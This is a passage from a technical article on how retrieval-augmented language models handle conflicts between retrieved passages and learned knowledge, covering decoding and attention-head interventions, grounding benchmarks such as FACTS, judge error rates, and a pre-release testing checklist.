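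and turns the scores back into probabilities. Only tokens near the top of either part of the formula are eligible, which keeps most stray words out.

With α = 1, only memory counts, and "Castillo" returns to 0.9. With α = 0, only the passage's influence counts, and "Fujimori" gets 0.86. With α = 0.5, the two p(y | x) terms cancel, leaving the square root of the ordinary probability, and "Castillo" stays ahead at 0.55. A program that always picks the most likely token would make the same choice at this setting as it would without CK-PLUG, which explains why the results stayed close to the baseline in tests.

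*Parameters vs. Context* reports that Llama 3 8B's memorization ratio on Natural Questions passages with false answers was 43.5% with ordinary decoding, 9.9% at α = 0 and 71.9% at α = 1. (The abstract gives the baseline as 42.1%, but that is the result at α = 0.5.) With corrections restricted to conflicts, 82.4% of the model's replies at α = 0 contained either the remembered answer or the passage's answer, nearly as many as the 83.7% under ordinary decoding. Correcting every token lowered the share to 53.8%.

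However, a correction based on entropy is most likely to miss the most convincing false passages, because they can make the model more certain of a wrong answer. A false passage that moves the model from 90% sure of one name to 95% sure of another lowers the entropy from 0.47 to 0.29. The gain is positive, so with the threshold at zero the program treats the passage as support and does nothing.

CK-PLUG can also set α automatically, by dividing the entropy with the passage by the sum of both entropies. It intervenes only when the entropy with the passage is larger, so α always exceeds 0.5 and the correction always leans towards memory, although Bi and colleagues present it as a balance between the sources. In the Castillo example, α is 0.67, which raises the probability of the outdated name from 0.60 to 0.71. With ordinary Wikipedia passages, this setting still improved results for 20 of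 24 combinations of model and task, mostly by one or two points, so a slight preference for memory can help when search results are mixed.

### Attention heads that change sides

Current language models are built on transformers, which pass each token's vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A natural guess is that some heads carry the passage's answer and others supply the answer learned in training.

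PH3, a 2024 method based on this idea, searches for "memory heads" and "context heads" and switches off whichever kind the operator doesn't want. The evidence is causal because the researchers change a component and measure the effect on the answer. A correlation alone would not show whether the component affects the answer or only tends to be active when the model gives it.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, repeated such tests with different kinds of passage and found that a head's effect can reverse depending on the passage. They asked the small model Gemma 2B for capital cities, set the output of one head at a time to zero, and recorded the probabilities of the passage's answer and the remembered one. With a single false sentence in the input, switching off one head in the middle layers raised the probability of the passage's answer by 0.13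 and lowered that of the remembered answer by 0.08, so the head seemed to promote the remembered answer. With a longer, coherent false passage, switching off the same head lowered the probability of the passage's answer by 0.17 and raised that of the remembered answer by 0.09. Two of the four heads that looked most like memory heads in the first test had the opposite effect in the second.

Li and colleagues explain that a head's effect depends on what it receives from earlier layers. This also makes interventions interfere with each other. With a coherent false passage, the remembered capital had a probability of 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the three most helpful raised it to 0.24, but with the ten most helpful off it was only 0.14.

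JuICE (short for "Just Run Twice") uses only four examples to select attention heads that help, or at least do no harm, under every kind of conflict. It first runs the model without interference and saves those heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, using a positive scale for heads that promote the wanted source and a negative scale for heads that work against it.

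A small theoretical model with two layers, each with one head, shows why the first run helps. The model learns both to recall facts and to copy from its input. Its second head copies while the first head is active, but recalls the fact when the first is switched off. Switching off both heads in one run therefore removes recall along with copying. JuICE avoids this by subtracting only what the heads contributed in the first, undisturbed run.

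The table shows how often Gemma 2B gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact such as capitals and book authors.

| Method | No false text | One false sentence | Longer false passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Prompt to use memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| PH3, with 200 examples | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

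The prompt worked poorly against the longer passage partly because these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. When used to favor the passage over memory, JuICE raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 38.7% to 58.4% on Natural Questions with swapped names. Context-aware decoding reached 56.9% on the same test without any search for attention heads. JuICE's clearest advantage is in getting the model to answer from memory despite a conflicting passage, which Li and colleagues demonstrated with short template questions about well-known facts.

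In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson ran causal tests on Atlas, which learned to use retrieved text during pretraining. They altered its internal signals and found that it relied more on the passage than on memory when both could supply the answer. They also distinguished a step that determines whether the passage is relevant from a later step that supports copying from it. That result fits Li and colleagues' view that the same component can serve different functions depending on the input.

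### Feed-forward layers and stored facts

Researchers often describe feed-forward layers as the place where a model keeps its facts. For a token's vector h, the output of such a layer is a sum over its neurons:

FFN(h) = Σ aⱼ × vⱼ, with aⱼ = f(h · kⱼ)

Each neuron j has a key kⱼ, which responds to some pattern in the input, and a value vⱼ, which the layer adds to the result. The function f keeps positive responses and shrinks negative ones towards zero. If a neuron's key matches "president of Peru", its value might push the output towards "Castillo".

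For ParamMute, Huang and colleagues measured the share of neurons with a positive aⱼ while Llama 3 8B processed answers that agreed with a passage and answers that contradicted it. In layers 20 to 29, more neurons were active for the contradicting answers. This evidence is correlational, and the contradicting answers were also wrong, because the researchers had collected all the answers by asking the model without passages, and the passages were accurate. The extra activity might therefore reflect an unreliable memory rather than a tendency to ignore the passage.

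They then tested causation by switching off the suspect layers. This made answers that contradicted the passage less probable, as expected if those layers supply them, but it also made correct answers harder to produce. With the passage in context, the right answer's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, rose from 7.4 to 46.9. The layers evidently help produce the remembered answer, but they also have other functions.

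ParamMute switches off eight such layers and then fine-tunes the model to rely on the passage over its memory, so the full method involves retraining. The next table separates the effects of the two parts, with figures averaged over six datasets in which the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right.

| Version | Passage's answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.4% | 10.9% |
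| Layers switched off, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Both | 69.5% | 6.2% |

Switching off the layers helped by itself but added less than one point when the model had already had the training. The choice of layers made a modest difference. With the same training and eight random layers switched off, the model gave the remembered answer 7.2% of the time. In another of the paper's measurements, switching off the layers without training lowered the similarity between the model's replies and the passage's answer from 0.81 to 0.63, which doesn't fit well with the second row.

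ProbeRAG, the method in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, looks for conflicts in the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers. GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and a search step keeps those closest to the question. A small classifier called a probe then reads the hidden state for each statement and predicts whether the statement contradicts the model's memory. The researchers trained the probe on pairs of original and edited facts, whose hidden states formed two clusters.

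Those clusters show that a classifier can find signs of a conflict in the network, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model uses those signs when it chooses an answer. The probe doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator could use it to flag conflicts for a person or for a stricter prompt. ProbeRAG instead tags the conflicting statements and fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that rewards attention to them. Tuning on examples with passages can also move attention towards the text, but ProbeRAG's loss rewards that shift directly.

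After this training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer to 91.7% of ConFiQA's single-step questions, up from 49.0%. ConFiQA also supplied training data, and the gains on other tests were smaller, from 53.1% to 64.4% on FaithEval and from 46.0% to 53.3% on SQuAD.

### Access, cost and harm

Scores for following false passages also show how often each method would mislead a user whose passage is wrong. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

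| Method and model | Access needed | Added work | False answers before | False answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify prompt, GPT-5.1 | Prompt | A few lines of input | 42.7% | 74.8% |
| Context-aware decoding, LLaMA 30B | Token probabilities | Second run without the passage | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| CK-PLUG at α = 0, Llama 3 8B | Token probabilities | Second run without the passage | 43.9% | 63.5% |
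| JuICE towards the passage, Gemma 2B | Weights | Search for heads, second full run | 38.7% | 58.4% |
| ParamMute, Llama 3 8B | Weights | Fine-tuning | 26.2% | 81.2% |
| ProbeRAG, Llama 3.1 8B | Weights | Fine-tuning, splitting every passage | 49.0% | 91.7% |

An operator can set some of these methods to favor either memory or the retrieved passage. At α = 1, CK-PLUG cut the false answers in its row from 43.9% to 22.5%, but the same setting would also favor an outdated memory over a correct passage. Like a prompt, CK-PLUG and JuICE can be adjusted for each question, whereas fine-tuning fixes the preference until someone retrains the model.

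Prompting is usually the only way to change which source a hosted model uses, and it is easy enough that other operators should try it first too. The prompt should say which source to follow when the passage and the model's memory disagree, since telling the model to check the passage doesn't settle that.

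## Judging the answers of a finished system

Short-answer conflict tests compare one name with another, but a finished system writes whole paragraphs that mix claims from the passages with claims from elsewhere. A tester therefore has to split each answer into its individual claims and judge them separately.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a user asks, "Who is the president of Peru, and how long is the term?" The search returns two passages. One reports that Keiko Fujimori took office as president on 28 July 2026 after a narrow win in the runoff. The other describes the Government Palace in Lima, where Peru's president works. The system gives this (invented) answer:

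"Keiko Fujimori, the daughter of former president Alberto Fujimori, is president of Peru. She took office on 28 July 2026 after a wide win in the runoff, and she works in the Government Palace in Lima."

The tester first splits the two sentences into five claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with the name. The tester must keep qualifiers such as "most" or "about", because dropping them could make a true claim false. The tester then compares each claim with the passages.

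| Claim | In the passages | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Keiko Fujimori is president of Peru | Supported | Yes |
| She is Alberto Fujimori's daughter | Not mentioned | Yes |
| She took office on 28 July 2026 | Supported | Yes |
| She won the runoff by a wide margin | Contradicted | No |
| She works in the Government Palace | Supported | Yes |

Three of the five claims have support, so the answer is 60% faithful, and four are true, so it is 80% correct.

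The last claim follows only from both passages together, so a checker that looks at one passage at a time would miss it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases. In each, the model reached the right verdict from two passages and marked both as partial support, but the system discarded the verdict because a rule required full support from a single passage.

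A separate check is whether the answer addresses the question. The user asked two things, but the reply never gives the length of the term. Deleting the second and fourth claims would make the answer 100% faithful but no more complete.

The share of supported claims is a lenient score for long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is fully supported only about 60% of the time. A law firm may care more about how often the whole answer is supported.

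Two projects from 2023 shaped how developers automate this work. In one of them, *RAGAS*, Es, James and colleagues had a language model extract the claims in an answer, check each against the retrieved passages and report the share that the passages supported. To test relevance, the model wrote questions that the answer would fit, and a program measured how similar they were to the user's question. A false answer can therefore score well on relevance if it addresses the user's question, which is one reason to keep the two scores separate.

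*RAGTruth*, by Niu, Wu and colleagues, supplies human labels for testing such checkers. Annotators read nearly 18,000 model responses and marked the exact words that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. A Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned on these labels found faulty responses more reliably than a prompted GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model.

### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google's test of long answers. It has 860 public and 859 private prompts, each with a document from the web, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. The documents cover fields such as finance, medicine and law, and average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The prompt writers avoided requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so the test mostly measures whether a model keeps to a text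 it can understand.

A response passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The invented answer about Peru would fail.

A model can score well under such a strict rule by saying very little. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The report supports that sentence, but it tells the user nothing new. The judge models therefore also check whether a response addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't. In the first version, a response was disqualified only if all three judges agreed that it failed this check. Disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

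Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues released the second version in December 2025 (*The FACTS Leaderboard*). They kept the prompts but replaced the judges (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows nine of the 15 models they tested, with 95% margins of error for grounding. The last column comes from a separate set of hard factual questions that models had to answer from memory.

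| Model | Grounding | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% ± 3.3 | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% ± 2.3 | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 | 57.1% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% ± 3.0 | 20.5% |

How well a model answers from memory is a poor guide to how well it sticks to the passages it is given. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 nearly swap places between the table's two columns. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. All of these models date from 2025 and have successors, so the table is more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model now.

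The headline "FACTS score", which readers can easily mistake for a grounding score, averages grounding with memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 3 Pro comes first on that average. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also uses the whole suite, so its FACTS result isn't a grounding score either.

Scores also depend on the version of the benchmark. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which collects developers' self-reported scores, gives 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and links to the first version's paper. With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. The prompts are the same, so stricter judging probably accounts for much of the gap.

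### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human rating on 75.9% of them and GPT-5 on 71.6%. People had rated about 79% of the responses as grounded, so a judge that rated every response as grounded would have matched them more often than either model.

Agreement is the wrong measure here because good responses outnumber bad ones. Readers can use the published precision and recall to calculate the two kinds of error separately.

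| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Approve everything | 0 of 68 | 0 of 252 |

Cheng and colleagues chose these two by macro F1, which gives equal weight to good and bad responses. That is a sensible criterion, but the judges are still weak. The judges in the first version were no stricter. With the prompts that Jacovi and colleagues selected, they accepted 32% to 56% of the ungrounded responses in a similar test.

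Errors on this scale compress the differences between systems. Let t be the true share of grounded responses, a the share of grounded responses that the judges approve, and b the share of ungrounded ones that they approve. Then

measured score = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Averaged over the two new judges, a is 0.78 and b is 0.42. A system that is truly 70% grounded would score 67%, and one that is 80% grounded would score 71%, so a real gap of ten points would shrink to less than four. With these values, no model could score below 42%, yet o3 and o4 mini did, so either the error rates differ between models or evasive responses lowered those two models' scores.

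Judges also favour their own writing. In the first version, models rated their own responses 3.23% higher on average than other models' responses. Both judges in the second version come from companies whose models they grade, and using two judges can reduce that bias but not eliminate it. The tests with false answer keys showed that graders also rely on memory instead of the text they should be checking against.

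Published rates of agreement between automatic and human judgments can look much better when the test material is easier. RAGAS matched human judgments of faithfulness 95% of the time, but the task was to pick the more faithful of two answers, one of which a model had written without seeing the passage. The differences in relevance were subtler, and agreement was 78% for answer relevance and 70% for passage relevance.

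Using a larger model as the judge doesn't reliably help. A companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), gave models 300 real-world claims along with the evidence that professional fact-checkers had used and some unrelated passages. A model with 9 billion parameters reached the right verdict on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family did so on 156. The larger model declined to give a verdict far more often and was no more accurate when it gave one. Asking the smaller model five times and taking the majority verdict raised its total to 196, a gain of about three percentage points that required five times as many calls.

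The same study includes a test that any developer can copy. The researchers removed the real evidence and left only the unrelated passages, so the models should not have given a verdict on any claim. They still gave verdicts on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because a model may have learned the answer in training, but a grader that approves a claim when the evidence is missing isn't checking the passages.

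### Figures from the model developers

Developers publish error rates for their own models, but most of these rates measure whether answers are true rather than whether they agree with the supplied passages. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 launch in 2025, covers answers to ordinary ChatGPT requests with web search available.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
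|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps in interpreting the error rates, because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims. GPT-5 made slightly fewer correct claims than the models it replaced, but the drop is far too small to explain the fall in errors.

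These figures are mainly useful for comparing models within the same report. According to Aigazine, a news site, OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.2 reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. For GPT-5 with thinking, the same card reports 1.1% and 7.3%, whereas the launch chart shows 4.5% and 4.8%, so the prompts or the grading must have changed.

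Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview deals more directly with missing evidence. One of its tests uses prompts that refer to an attachment the user never attached or a placeholder nobody filled in, and another asks for work with tools the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card, reports that 84.8% of replies invented nothing, which leaves about one in seven that described something that wasn't there.

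### Search, reading or grading

An answer can be marked wrong because of a fault in the search, the model's reading or the grading, and each needs a different fix. To tell them apart, a developer has to save the retrieved passages with every answer. For each answer marked wrong, the developer can then check whether the collection contained the evidence, whether the search found it, whether it reached the model's input, and whether a person would also call the answer wrong.

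Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence in this way for 293 claims. A model with 9 billion parameters had to decide whether the retrieved passages supported each claim, refuted it or left it undecidable. They call this model the judge, but it does the job of the answering model in a question-answering system. It first worked with small collections containing only evidence that human annotators had selected, so the search could hardly fail. It then worked with the full collections, which were 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each real-world claim, an archive of web pages.

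The table sorts the errors on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| Where the evidence was lost | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but left out of the model's input | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| In the input, and the verdict was still wrong | 56 | 20 |
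| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, a better search would have fixed almost no errors. With the full ones, most errors occurred when evidence was missing, but that doesn't prove the missing evidence caused them. Of 60 real-world claims for which the archive lacked a page the annotators had cited, the model still got 23 right. The last row for the full collections is also less certain than it looks, because for real-world claims the researchers could check only that text from the cited page had reached the model. The relevant sentence might have been elsewhere on that page.

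Searching more didn't help. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, an agent that planned its own searches made 8.8 model calls per claim and was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search. The agent also returned the complete evidence for only 233 claims, while the single search did so for 309.

Some apparent reading errors came from the system's safeguards. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The search found the sentence that refutes this, and the model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safeguard rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because it found no supporting passage. Anyone who saw only the final answer would have blamed the search or an overcautious model.

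Another rule required a second review of claims about who said what. This review overturned ten verdicts, seven of which had been correct. The rule also applied to the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because it classified "states" as a verb of speech. Together, the rules cut the number of correct verdicts on the 100 real-world claims from 71 to 65. Developers who add such checks should record the answer before and after each check.

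The answer key can also be at fault. In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim had started on a satirical or fake news site. The annotators counted that as refutation, while the model's output was that the passages contained nothing about the event itself. Either position is defensible, and improving the search or the model would not settle which one the product should adopt.

### Legal research tools in 2024

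In the best-known field test of commercial products, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI). Some vendors had advertised that retrieval removed or avoided invented citations.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Practical Law hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw on about 33%. The tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, which hallucinated on 43%, but much worse than their advertising claimed.

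Lexis+ AI and Practical Law hallucinated at the same rate over all the questions, but Lexis+ AI gave an accurate, supported answer to 65% of them and Practical Law to only about 20%. Most of Practical Law's replies were refusals or otherwise incomplete. When incomplete replies are excluded, roughly a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers and nearly half of Practical Law's were hallucinated.

Legal search needs more than relevant text, as one error shows. Asked about the standard for abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Such an answer could still get a good faithfulness score because it matches a real judgment. The percentages describe the products of spring 2024, so a firm choosing a tool today would have to test the current versions on its own questions.

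### A release checklist

A developer can test six kinds of case before releasing a new model, prompt or search component. "Known" questions are ones the model reliably answers without passages.

| Question | Passages | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Known | True | The passages don't spoil answers that were right without them |
| Known | False | The answer comes from the source that the policy puts first |
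| Known | Missing the answer | A passage-only system declines; any other answers from memory and labels the answer as such |
| Unknown | True | The answer covers every part of the question, and each claim has support |
| Unknown | False | The citation leads the reader to the page and its date, since the model can't detect the error |
| Unknown | Missing the answer | The system declines and names what is missing |

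The test itself also needs preparation:

- Run the old and the new version on the same questions, and save the passages with each answer.
- Run the old version twice to see how much its results vary by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated a run with the full collections, 21 of 293 verdicts changed between right and wrong, although the model's input was identical for all but one claim.
- Have people label a few hundred claims, and report separately how many bad ones the automatic judge misses and how many good ones it rejects.
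- Decide in advance which of the six cases must not get worse, because an average can hide a loss in one of them.

The number of questions depends on how often the two versions differ. If q is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other wrong, and d is the change in accuracy the developer wants to detect, the number needed is about

n = 7.85 × q / d²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For a change of five percentage points, d is 0.05.

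| Questions on which the versions differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 314 |
| 20% | 628 |
| 30% | 942 |

If accuracy is near 80%, detecting a five-point change takes about 900 questions for each version when the two versions are tested on different questions. When both versions answer the same questions and their results differ on 20% of them, it takes about 630 questions in total. Each kind of case needs that many, so a developer who wants to detect a five-point change in all six kinds needs nearly 3,800. Ten questions about one document also give the developer less information than ten questions that are each about a different document.

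A test of 100 questions is far too small to detect a small improvement. If 20 results change, the new version must gain at least ten more correct answers than it loses, a net change of ten points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An inaccurate judge makes improvements even harder to detect. With the error rates of the FACTS judges, a real improvement of five points would appear as less than two, and detecting it would take roughly eight times as many questions as with a perfect judge.
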